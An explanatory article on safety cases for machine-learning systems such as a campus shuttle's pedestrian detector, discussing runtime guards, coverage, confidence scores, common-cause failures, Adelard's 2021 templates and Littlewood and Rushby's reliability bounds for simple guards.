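# Whether a safety case for machine learning should rest on measured safety performance as well as guard design

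## Safety cases, guards and the question of measured performance

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Safety cases are well established in nuclear power, rail and aerospace, and engineers now write them for systems with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification. They often add a guard, a second component that monitors the learned one, its inputs or its surroundings and triggers a safe response when it detects trouble. The safety case then relies on the guard's design. Specialists disagree about whether it must also include measurements of how well the learned component and the guard perform.

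On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, and the safety case is central to them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), published shortly before the vote, explains that a manufacturer must assemble claims, arguments and supporting evidence for an authority to review. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says that the manufacturer must also keep monitoring and reporting how its vehicles perform on the road.

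### Claims, argument and evidence

Suppose a small electric shuttle carries visitors around a university campus. It has a camera and an image-recognition program, the detector, which must find pedestrians. The operator wants to claim that the shuttle will not run anyone over. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object.

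Nobody can test such a broad claim directly, so the engineers break it into smaller ones. One is that the detector finds any pedestrian in the shuttle's path at 20 metres or more. Another is that the shuttle stops within 12 metres from its top speed of 25 kilometres an hour. The evidence is whatever establishes the facts, in this case a log of test images and a set of braking measurements. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, if the detector finds a pedestrian at 20 metres and the shuttle takes 12 metres to stop, it halts with 8 metres to spare. Britain's Ministry of Defence wants a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online guidance, quotes this phrase from the ministry's safety standard. An assurance case has the same structure but can concern any property,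 such as security.

All of this holds only within the system's operating domain (often called the "operational design domain"), the stated conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which its makers intend it to work. The shuttle's domain might be dry campus roads in daylight. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) gives an obvious example of leaving such a domain, in which someone relies on the self-driving feature on a rainy night. The test log provides no evidence about how safe that trip would be.

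### Why a learned component fits badly

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers assure conventional software. They show first that the requirements would make the system safe, then that the written specification of what the program must do meets those requirements, and finally that the implementation meets the specification.

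This sequence breaks down in the middle for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can specify in pixel values what a pedestrian is. The model learns its behaviour from examples, so the limits of its competence are hard to determine, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey of guards, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. One of their examples is a detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. If it fails to detect them, an inspector could not have found the fault in any line of a specification.

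Inspecting the trained model does not fill the gap. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted in training, and no engineer can tell from them why the detector accepts one shape but not another. Developers hope that a network which handles its training examples will handle all similar ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method that guarantees this. The network's confidence score is also a poor substitute, since a network can give a wrong answer a high score.

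When the operator retrains the detector with winter photographs, the weights change, and the old test log is a record of a program that is no longer in use. Lee and colleagues raise a harder version of this problem for applications that depend on another company's large language model. That company may update the model without notice, so the application's owner cannot even freeze the version that the safety case covers.

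### Guards, recovery actions and how they fail

The usual remedy is to require less trust in the learned component by running a guard alongside it. On the shuttle, the camera sends images to the detector, which sends its output to the driving software. Suppose the guard is a short conventional program that compares the brightness, contrast and noise of each image with the range found in the training images. If an image falls outside that range, the guard fires and the shuttle brakes. Braking is the recovery action, meaning whatever the system does after a guard fires. Other authors call the guard a safety monitor, checker or supervisor.

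Some guards check the input, as this one does, and others check activity inside the network. Others check the output for implausible patterns, such as an object that flickers in and out of successive video frames, or compare it with a second sensor. Ferreira and colleagues find that most studies of guards for learned models stop at raising a flag and give less attention to the choice of recovery action. They also see problems with the standard recovery actions. A simpler backup controller is hard to build if it too must recognise what is on the road. Handing over to a human driver is dangerous when there is no time to react, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway.

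Four terms describe how well a guard does its job:

- A **miss** is a failure to detect something that is there. The detector misses when a person is in the road and it reports nobody. The guard misses when a dangerous situation arises and it does not fire.
- A **false alarm** is a firing when nothing was wrong. Low sun strikes the lens, the road is empty, and the shuttle brakes hard anyway.
- **Coverage** is the share of dangerous situations that the guard detects and averts, out of all those that arise. If the detector's errors put 100 people in danger and the guard stops the shuttle in time for 70 of them, coverage is 70%. A guard that fires too late to prevent the collision earns nothing.
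- A **common-cause failure** is one cause that makes two supposedly separate components fail together. The shuttle's guard and detector take the same picture from the same camera, so one smear on the lens could defeat both.

Coverage is a stricter measure than the share of bad inputs that the guard rejects, which is the figure most machine-learning papers report. That figure does not account for whether the brakes had time to work or whether the error mattered. For example, a detector that misses a person on a distant lawn has made an error that endangers no one. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) similarly criticizes existing guards for looking for wrong predictions rather than violations of the whole system's safety requirements.

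Narrowing the range of images that the guard accepts lets it catch more failures, but also makes it stop the shuttle unnecessarily more often. One common research measure is the share of bad inputs that the guard detects when it is set to accept 95% of valid ones. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, rejecting the other 5% of valid inputs would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average, if every rejected picture triggered the brakes.

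The failure rates of a detector and its guard can be multiplied to give the failure rate of the pair only if the two fail independently. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 100, and the guard, tested separately, fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the pair misses one pedestrian in 10,000. But if low sun causes half of the detector's misses and disables the guard every time, the pair misses about one in 200. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence for a given pair. They also see no strong reason to expect it, because some scenes are hard and every system that looks at them may fail at once.

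A guard is much easier to verify if it needs no learned perception. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can have a guard made of ordinary navigation equipment, which engineers can verify by established methods. A car among pedestrians is harder to guard. A laser rangefinder can detect something ahead but can't distinguish a person from a moving vehicle, and a car that stops for everything is of little use. A guard that can distinguish them probably relies on machine learning itself, so it has the same verification problem as the component it checks.

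### Three kinds of evidence

Functional-safety standards, the engineering rules for safety-related electronics and software, offer a short way to build a safety case. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes how to apply it to learned components. Engineers show that the guard is sufficiently independent of the learned component, analyse how the two could fail together, and remove the causes. They may then treat the learned component as not safety-related. The guard takes on the safety requirement and must meet the level of rigour originally assigned to the component. Is such a safety case enough, or must its claims also reflect the measured performance of the learned component and guard?

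The answer depends on what sort of evidence is on the table, and there are three sorts that are easy to run together.

Evidence that the guard is well designed concerns the plan. It addresses whether the engineers have identified the hazards, whether the condition that the guard checks corresponds to danger, and whether the recovery action leads to a safe state. This evidence includes hazard analyses, expert reviews and studies of common-cause failures.

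Evidence that the guard is **correctly built**, meaning that the running program matches the plan, can be extremely strong. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a guard for robots that work beside people, with computer-checked proofs that every action the guard selects complies with its safety policy and that the guard always selects the least restrictive action the policy permits. But no proof about a program can establish how often a sensor will misjudge the position of a worker's arm.

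Evidence of **measured safety** shows how often the learned component and guard together do the safe thing in conditions that represent real use. We call this delivered performance.

The shuttle example, which uses invented numbers, shows how the design and the construction can both pass while the results fail. Reviewers agree that dark, foggy and noisy images are a known cause of missed pedestrians, that the guard checks for them, and that braking is safe at campus speeds. A proof confirms that the program orders braking within a tenth of a second whenever an image leaves the permitted range. The operator has set a target of at most one unhandled miss per 1,000 encounters, and it stages 10,000 encounters with dummies, chosen to match a normal year on campus. The detector misses 200 of the dummies. The guard stops the shuttle in time in 60 of those cases, so its coverage is 30%, and the shuttle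 hits the other 140, compared with the ten allowed by the target.

Most of the 140 people were in good light, half hidden behind a parked van or bent over a bicycle chain, and the pictures had ordinary brightness, contrast and noise. The guard worked as intended, since it was designed to catch out-of-distribution inputs, which are those unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues warn that some of these inputs are harmless and that inputs can be dangerous even when they look familiar.

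The trial showed that the guard checked for the wrong thing, a mistake that competent reviewers had missed. The guard may therefore have been badly designed, but even a reviewer who had thought of the parked van would have needed a count to know whether it accounted for two misses or 130.

The count also has to cover the whole system, because good parts can combine badly. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never worked out a path for her. They call the car's method of combining sensor data particularly poor. Better methods have since replaced it, but nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for those.

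Engineers came to rely on design evidence mainly because measurement alone cannot practically establish very low failure rates. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of running that long again without a failure is only about even. Commercial aircraft need a rate of around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a test would have to run for about a billion hours, or more than 110,000 years, to support it. Prior confidence that a system has few or no faults lets the same test support a stronger claim, by a factor of roughly ten according to Bloomfield and Rushby. But that confidence comes from understanding the design, which a learned component does not offer. Testing is feasible for a target like the shuttle's, one failure in 1,000, provided the trials are a fair sample of use.

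Running a guard does not by itself provide the needed measure of safety performance. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that guards in service typically signal whether a constraint has been violated, without quantifying the probability of failure. A record of when the guard fired also omits the cases it missed, so someone has to find those by other means.

Measured performance is not new to safety cases. Before the ministry accepts a system, the ASEMS procedure calls for a report demonstrating that the system has reached the agreed levels of safety performance or that solutions have been identified. It is still disputed whether a learned component has to meet this requirement if it has a guard. A safety case might rest on the guard alone and give the learned component no credit, which Bloomfield and Rushby place at one end of a spectrum. It might instead rest on measurements of the system in use, or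 it might need both, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) ask for in their argument templates for autonomous systems.

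## Adelard's 2021 templates for autonomous systems

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for Britain's Ministry of Defence. They had in mind an unarmed vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. Each template is an outline of a safety case. It contains the claims and the reasoning that connects them, and the engineers of a particular system supply the evidence. When they published the templates in February 2021, they had not yet filled one in for an actual vehicle. They based their recommendations on reasoning, a review of other people's test results and two workshops with outside experts.

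The template for guards divides the claim that a sensor is safe to use into three smaller claims: the learned sensor has the required properties, the guards detect when the system is leaving its permitted range of operation, and the recovery action brings it back. A "side claim" must explain why these three together are enough. The authors consider this structure unremarkable and expect most of the work to go into the side claim.

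Adelard's 2021 templates comment on measured performance in section 7.3.1, at the end of a discussion of a guard that relies on a neural network's own confidence score. They state that the claims must match the safety performance the technology delivers in practice, as well as describe how engineers designed and built the guard, but they don't elaborate. The confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but isn't one, and an engineer can't determine from design documents how low it may fall before the vehicle should stop.

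### Guards for the surroundings, the model and its output

The template allows three types of guard. An environment guard checks whether conditions resemble those in the sensor's training data. Some differences are obvious. For example, a photocell can show that it is too dark to fly a drone, and engineers can test the photocell on a bench. To detect subtle differences, the guard must combine several measurements quickly enough for the result to be useful.

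A health guard monitors the learned model itself for signs of stress, such as unusual patterns of activity inside the network or an answer that flips when the input barely changes. A behaviour guard checks the system's inputs and outputs against fixed limits. This works well for simple quantities but poorly for complex behaviour, because the right limit often depends on circumstances. For example, a top speed that is safe in sunshine is too fast in heavy rain. A range check will also miss erratic jumps in a learned component's output if every value stays within the permitted range.

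In their worked example, the authors keep machine learning out of the guards, because guards need more assurance than the sensor and a learned guard might be impossible to verify. This is easy when the guard is a photocell. For detecting subtle differences, however, the first candidate they examine is a score that the learned sensor computes about itself. They accept that this score would probably not be diverse enough to serve as a monitor on its own, and they want a health guard alongside it.

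### A confidence score that is not a probability

The score comes from *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018), which explains it using the example of a school test. A student may ask for hints but loses a few marks for each one. The student does best by asking only when unsure, so the number of hints shows how unsure the student was.

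The method gives the network a second output, c, alongside its prediction P. During training, the error is measured on the blend cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the correct answer. The blend is the prediction alone when c is 1, and the correct answer alone, with no error, when c is 0. A separate penalty, which grows as c falls, keeps the network from outputting c = 0 every time. Training minimises the error of the blend plus λ times this penalty, where the weight λ sets how heavily hints are penalised.

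A small calculation shows why c is not the probability of being right. Suppose an image contains a pedestrian and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of only 0.2. With c at 0.5, the blend raises that to 0.6. DeVries and Taylor use logarithms for both the error and the penalty, so the value of c that minimizes the total loss for this image is λ / ((1 + λ) × 0.8). That comes to 0.42 if λ is 0.5, 0.63 if λ is 1, and 0.83 if λ is 2. The network makes the same mistake each time, but its "confidence" doubles when λ, a training setting, is raised from 0.5 to 2.

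DeVries and Taylor found that c often drifted to 1 for every image as training went on, so they set a budget for the penalty, and the training program keeps adjusting λ to meet it. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify requiring a fixed amount of uncertainty. If every image in a set is perfectly clear, confidence ought to be high for all of them.

In service there is no correct answer to blend in. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the network predicts unaided and c serves only as a score for detecting failures and unfamiliar inputs. The guard fires when c is at or below a threshold. Since the scale of c is arbitrary, engineers can find the threshold only by running the network on images and counting what each setting catches. DeVries and Taylor warn that a small change in the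 threshold can greatly affect how well the guard works. They also found that familiar kinds of image that the network gets wrong are a good substitute for unfamiliar images, so engineers may not need a large collection of unfamiliar images.

Retraining the network changes what a given value of c means, so the developers have to find the threshold again. Bloomfield and colleagues think this may be impractical for some applications. If a safety case rests only on the claim that "the guard fires below 0.7", that claim would still be true after retraining, even though the guard might catch half as much as before.

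In its developers' tests, the method beat two earlier techniques in almost every comparison. Those tests used images 32 pixels square. The networks had learned to recognise house numbers or everyday things such as dogs and ships, and the unfamiliar inputs were other photographs or random noise. These inputs are quite different from a person half hidden behind a parked van, who may not look unfamiliar to a network.

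The appendix to the Adelard report gives a more useful way to state what such a guard achieves, using two measures from Henne and others. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong but its confidence score is above the threshold, so the guard raises no alarm. The remaining accuracy rate is the share on which the model is right and its score is above the threshold. On a benchmark of German road signs, some methods kept more than 80% of inputs as correct and confident, with fewer than 0.1% wrong and confident. Learned confidence gave lower scores than a method that polls several networks, but the two separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, at thresholds of roughly 0.7 and 0.9 respectively. The report concludes that a requirement should specify the two rates and let the threshold be set separately for each trained model. A claim in that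 form reflects the measured performance of the model and its guard together.

### Asking whether the answer survives small changes

Adelard's templates use attribution-based confidence for the health guard, a method from *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019). The method treats a prediction as doubtful if slightly altering the input would change the prediction.

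The method needs a baseline input, for example an all-black image. It estimates how much each feature of the current image, such as a pixel, contributes to the network's answer. Then it makes many altered copies, resetting some features in each to their baseline values. The chance of resetting a feature is proportional to its contribution divided by its value, so influential features change most often. This focus is needed because searching evenly around a million-pixel image would take far too long for a moving vehicle. The score is the share of copies on which the network gives its original answer. If that answer was "pedestrian" and the network gives it for 940 of 1,000 copies, the score is 0.94. Bloomfield and colleagues regard the score as conservative because the method concentrates on the features most likely to overturn the answer.

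Unlike c, this score is a real proportion, can be compared between models and, according to the report's appendix, needs no new calibration after retraining. But it is the proportion of altered copies that keep the same answer, and that answer can be wrong. The main text therefore says that engineers may still need evidence to validate the score and may have to convert it into a measure of safety performance before using it in a claim.

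Because the score measures how steady the network's answers are, Bloomfield and colleagues also say the method cannot serve as an environment guard. An unfamiliar input may lie in a region where the network gives the same answer to everything. Altered copies of that input are unfamiliar in much the same way, so they all get that answer and the score is high. Jha and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where the score was low on out-of-distribution data and so was the network's accuracy. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this evidence but doubt that it holds for every application.

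One of their reasons, that the network might give the unfamiliar input the same answer as the baseline, matters a good deal for a pedestrian detector. A detector shown an all-black baseline image will presumably report nobody. If it also reports nobody when a person is crouching in the road, resetting pixels to black will tend to leave that answer unchanged, because it makes the picture more like the baseline. The score will then be high even though the detector has made an error that could kill someone. A different baseline might help, but only a test on missed pedestrians would show whether it does.

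Other confidence scores have other meanings. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used object detector, draws a box around each object and gives it a confidence score. The score is the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by a measure of how well the box fits. A score of 50% can mean an even chance that a perfectly placed box contains an object, or certainty that a badly placed box does. A driving program should probably treat those cases differently. The templates cite a survey that compared more than 50 confidence measures for one task, judging depth from a pair of cameras.

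### From benchmark scores to failure rates

Sections 8 and 9 of the report deal with the learned sensor. The authors arrange evidence about it in four layers: performance on generic public data, on data chosen for the application, in simulation, and in the real environment. Each layer tends to use its own metrics, and the authors regard combining them as a key challenge.

Safety engineers want to know the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a component fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. Machine-learning papers mostly report recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. Benchmarks often combine the two into an average over many threshold settings, but a vehicle runs at one setting, so the average is of little use for judging its performance. The report's example from the generic layer is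 version 3 of YOLO, which processed at least 20 images a second on a public collection of everyday photographs. That result supports a claim about speed, but according to the report it is unlikely to support one about how well the detector will find objects in a particular application.

Adelard also lists example claims that the available evidence might support. In the section on guards, it presents some of these as plausible for current technology. In section 9, it calls the example claims "rather speculative" and says the list illustrates the gap between the metrics a safety case needs and those that researchers report.

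One example claim is that YOLO correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, based on a recall of 0.87, at a precision of 0.85, on traffic-light data. The authors attach two conditions, that the lights in the data represent those on the vehicle's roads and that retraining has not made the detector worse. Counting individual images is also the wrong way to measure safety. A car approaching a junction takes many pictures, so missing a light in one of them is harmless. The danger is missing a red light in every picture until it is too late to brake. Another example claim, that the detector finds all red lights from further away than the vehicle's stopping distance, is much closer to what a safety case needs. In the supporting test, the detector found every red light within 1.6 seconds, at 80 metres or more.

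The next claim is that a system identifies 95% of traffic lights in Vitória, a Brazilian city, with 60% confidence. Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, tested their system there on recordings from five routes. The car has a map of the lights that matter on its route. When one is within 100 metres, the software calculates where it should appear in the image and discards any detection too far from that spot. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the system found 96% of red lights within 100 metres, and 94% of the lights it identified as green were green. Without the map, the same detector's average precision was 0.85 on a set of German images and 0.55 on Brazilian ones.

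If the 60% is a statistical confidence, it is a weak requirement. A system could meet it by identifying 18 randomly chosen lights correctly in a row, whereas 95% confidence would take 59. The claim also needs to define its operating domain more narrowly than by naming a city, since Possatti and colleagues excluded rain, snow and night driving from their study. It also counts the wrong errors, since most misses only delay the car, which slows and if necessary stops when their software cannot make out an expected light. The dangerous error is mistaking red for green, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a separate claim for that.

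They also propose the claim that a GPS-based guard reduces false detections of traffic lights by 80%, but they cite no measurement that yields this figure. A safety claim would also need a starting rate, because 80% fewer could still be many, and it would have to distinguish false greens from false reds. The guard can also cause failures. Temporary lights at roadworks are not on the map, so software like that in Vitória would ignore them even if the detector recognised them perfectly. The authors therefore list a companion claim that the maps are adequately up to date.

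The claim in the last example is that the whole vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The evidence is 110 disengagements, occasions when the software gave up control or the human driver took it, in 1.4 million miles of testing in California. That is about 79 disengagements per million miles, and the usual statistical upper limit for such a rate is close to 89, so the claim counts every disengagement as a crash. The report mentions simulations by Google's self-driving project in which about one in five of the drivers' interventions had prevented a collision, which suggests that the true crash rate was far lower.

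The comparison with ordinary cars is uncertain too. A footnote gives their crash rate as about 2 per million miles and an appendix gives 4.7, so the bound is between 19 and 45 times the human rate. To base a safety claim on that bound, the operator would need counts of actual or probable crashes from one version of the software on a known mix of roads. The Californian records don't show the type of road, and manufacturers differ in which disengagements they report. The authors doubt that road testing alone can supply enough miles, and they suggest conservative Bayesian inference, which takes well-founded prior confidence into account.

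Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work through one such conversion in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. In their simplified example, a car must stop at stop signs on German public roads. They count a failure when an image contains a stop sign but the component reports none and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.002, shown with 99.99% confidence. If warnings are ignored, the model must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 representative images of stop signs to meet this target. That is a rate of about 0.0015, which is below 0.002 to allow for chance in the sample.

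The templates then allow for use outside the operating domain, for instance after the car has crossed into France. If that accounts for 0.05% of use, and the model is assumed in the worst case to always fail there, the upper limit from testing must come down from 0.002 to about 0.0015. Under the templates' definition of failure, a miss that triggers a warning doesn't count, so a guard lowers the failure rate only through the misses it catches.

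Dong, Huang and colleagues, two of whom work at Dstl, take a similar approach in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They express reliability as the probability of misclassifying an input drawn at random according to how often each kind occurs in use. Both methods still need a representative sample, and obtaining one is the hard part.

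### What happens when sensors fail together

An obvious remedy for an inadequate sensor is to add more, and Bloomfield and colleagues give two calculations of the effect. In the first, two cameras with different detection programs each have a recall of 0.85, so each misses 15% of vehicles. If the misses are independent, both cameras miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). Bloomfield and colleagues also calculate that a majority verdict from five independent sensors, each with a recall and precision of 0.9, has a recall and precision of 0.991. The recall is correct, because three or more of the five sensors miss together in 0.86% of cases. The precision is 0.991 only if half of all inputs contain the object.

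Both results assume that the sensors are independent, as the authors acknowledge. They ask for evidence of independence or, as they think more likely, for limits on how dependent the sensors are. Littlewood and Rushby showed how to avoid this assumption when one of two channels is very simple, but a camera with a learned detector is not a very simple channel.

Dependence between the cameras increases the share of vehicles that both miss. Suppose that half of each camera's misses have a cause that affects both cameras, such as a type of vehicle missing from both sets of training data. Both cameras then miss 7.5% of vehicles for a shared reason. Each camera independently misses 8.1% of the rest, so both miss another 0.6% of all vehicles by coincidence, and the pair misses 8.1% in total. The table gives the results for other shares of common-cause misses, and for the five sensors.

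| Share of each sensor's misses that blind all sensors at once | Two cameras (recall 0.85 each): both miss | Five sensors (recall 0.9 each): majority misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| All | 15% | 10% |

Shared misses raise the failure rate by a larger factor in the larger group. With half the misses shared, a majority vote of five sensors fails six times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Adding sensors can't fix this, because even a hundred would all miss the same 5% of objects.

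The expected dependence between sensor errors varies with the cause. The authors think that rain degrades several sensors in different ways, so their errors conflict and the system can detect the problem. An object missing from every sensor's training data is worse, because all the sensors may miss it and produce no conflict to detect.

The appendix to Adelard's templates suggests that shared misses are common, at least from one video frame to the next. On a public benchmark for tracking pedestrians, one of the best systems detected about 76% of people, counted frame by frame. If its misses were independent, a person in view for 20 frames would go undetected in more than 16 of them about twice in 100 million cases. But the system missed 21.9% of people for more than 80% of their time in view. Whatever made a person hard to see in one frame evidently lasted into the next. According to the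 appendix, this casts doubt on any benefit claimed for looking repeatedly. It also weakens the hope that a car will detect in the tenth picture what it missed in the first nine.

### Doubts that a guard's safety case must answer

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, and the safety case has to answer it. The authors collected defeaters for guards at a workshop in July 2020 and listed a possible answer to each.

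One doubt is that nobody has validated the guard's confidence measure sufficiently. The authors propose independent review and analysis in response. A reviewer can discover that a score is not a probability, as the authors did, but cannot deduce the right threshold. Their own appendix sets a stronger requirement by calling for extensive testing to justify the threshold. Researchers have run such tests on three guards for an aircraft's runway detector.

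A guard that fires too readily can make the wider system unsafe, as can one that fires too seldom. The templates call for engineers to analyse this trade-off for the whole system and to simulate it early in the design. The two rates from the road-sign benchmark illustrate the trade-off, since a model that is never confident has a remaining error rate of zero but leaves the vehicle unable to move. An attacker might exploit this by feeding the sensor images that lower the model's confidence, so that the vehicle keeps stopping.

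Adelard recommends giving the guard a different type of input data and a separate computer from the machine-learning component, so that the two are less likely to fail from the same cause. Failing that, engineers should acknowledge that their failures are partly dependent and include this dependence in the calculation. A guard that takes too long to complete its checks needs a simpler design.

If tests show that the guard misses dangerous situations, Adelard suggests improving it or testing it further to learn more about its limits. Further testing doesn't make the guard miss fewer dangerous situations, so it helps only if the engineers then claim less for the guard, which is one of the templates' general remedies.

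When a guard itself contains machine learning and nobody can fully verify its behaviour, the templates let designers either restrict themselves to algorithms they can verify or argue for the guard's reliability instead of its correctness. An argument for reliability depends on the guard's measured coverage.

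## Littlewood and Rushby's argument for relying on a simple guard

Adelard's templates let designers argue that a guard is correct, instead of measuring its reliability, if they build it from algorithms they can verify. The best justification for this is Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), which proved that a guard simple enough to have no faults can support a far lower failure rate than engineers could establish by testing.

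### What testing alone can show

Suppose engineers test a system on n occasions drawn at random from real use, and it never fails. If its probability of failure on each occasion were p, the chance of n successes would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, the engineers need n to be large enough that this chance is at most 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so n has to be at least about 3/p.

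A target of one failure in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p trials if the engineers leave the system unchanged. If they repair it, they have to start counting again because the repaired system is a new one. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies this long-established method to learned classifiers, on the assumption that developers have already tuned the classifier to pass.

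The rule is impractical for aircraft because the tests would take too long. Littlewood and Rushby explain the usual target with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems that can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, and none of these failures should happen in the life of the fleet, each type of failure can have a rate of only about one in a billion hours. A failure-free test of a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, would give 63% confidence in that rate, and 95% confidence would take three times as long. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that running a billion hours of tests would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

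Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the total time on test rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extrapolated the same trend for six programs. Finding just the last fault that kept each program from meeting the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

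Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to test for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000, if the trials match real use and the testers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Claims of lower probabilities need another source of confidence.

### Deriving the bound

The idea grew out of one author's work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and might have had no design faults.

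Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex main system, A, and a simple guard, B, either of which can bring the plant or vehicle to a safe state. pA is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. They call a guard "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs, and pB is the probability that B is imperfect. A pB of 0.01 therefore means there is a 1% chance that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail, whereas pA measures how often A fails.

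If A works, the system is safe whatever the state of the guard. If A fails and the guard is perfect, the guard saves the situation. The system can fail only if A fails and the guard is imperfect, so:

P(system fails) = P(system fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect)

Nobody knows how often an imperfect guard would fail when needed. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The first term on the right is then 1, which leaves:

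P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB

The guard either contains a fault or doesn't before the demand arrives, and this has no effect on whether A fails on that demand. The probability that A fails, given that B is imperfect, is therefore just pA:

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare such a calculation to drawing one ball from each of two urns. The first urn holds a ball for every possible demand, and the ball is black if A fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for every program the guard's developers might have written, and the ball is black if that program is imperfect. The two draws are independent.

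Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels is wrong because a hard demand may defeat both. The correct formula adds a term for how far the same demands are difficult for both channels, and engineers rarely know its value. Littlewood and Rushby don't need that term because their bound already assumes that an imperfect guard fails on exactly the demands that defeat A.

### What assessors still have to judge

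The derivation treats pA and pB as known, but assessors have to estimate them, and one estimate can affect the other. If A fails in a test, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the safety requirements, and so doubt the guard too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault makes the system certain to fail. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

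They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the bound is 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so improving the guard can at most halve the bound.

Littlewood and Povyakalo proposed a different way to handle linked estimates, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. This calculation covers faults in the shared requirements only if the assessor has allowed for them in those two beliefs.

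Experts judge the value of pB. Evidence for a low value includes a precise specification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. A single test failure invalidates the claim, and the developers have to replace the guard. Littlewood and Rushby think that values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Two years later, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) was still proposing an experiment to check whether confidence that software has no faults can be used to predict how long it will run without failing.

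Testing does little to raise confidence that a guard is perfect, since a guard with a minute failure probability would pass the same tests. Zhao and colleagues report that, if an assessor starts from weak enough assumptions, even an infinite run of successes may not raise that confidence at all. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a probability of failure on demand no greater than some tiny number ε. In their example, a reactor needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years. An ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, which for practical purposes is as good as perfection.

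If pB now stands for the probability that the guard is not quasi-perfect, the bound is ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB. The first term covers the case where the guard is quasi-perfect but still fails. If ε is zero, the bound reduces to Littlewood and Rushby's result.

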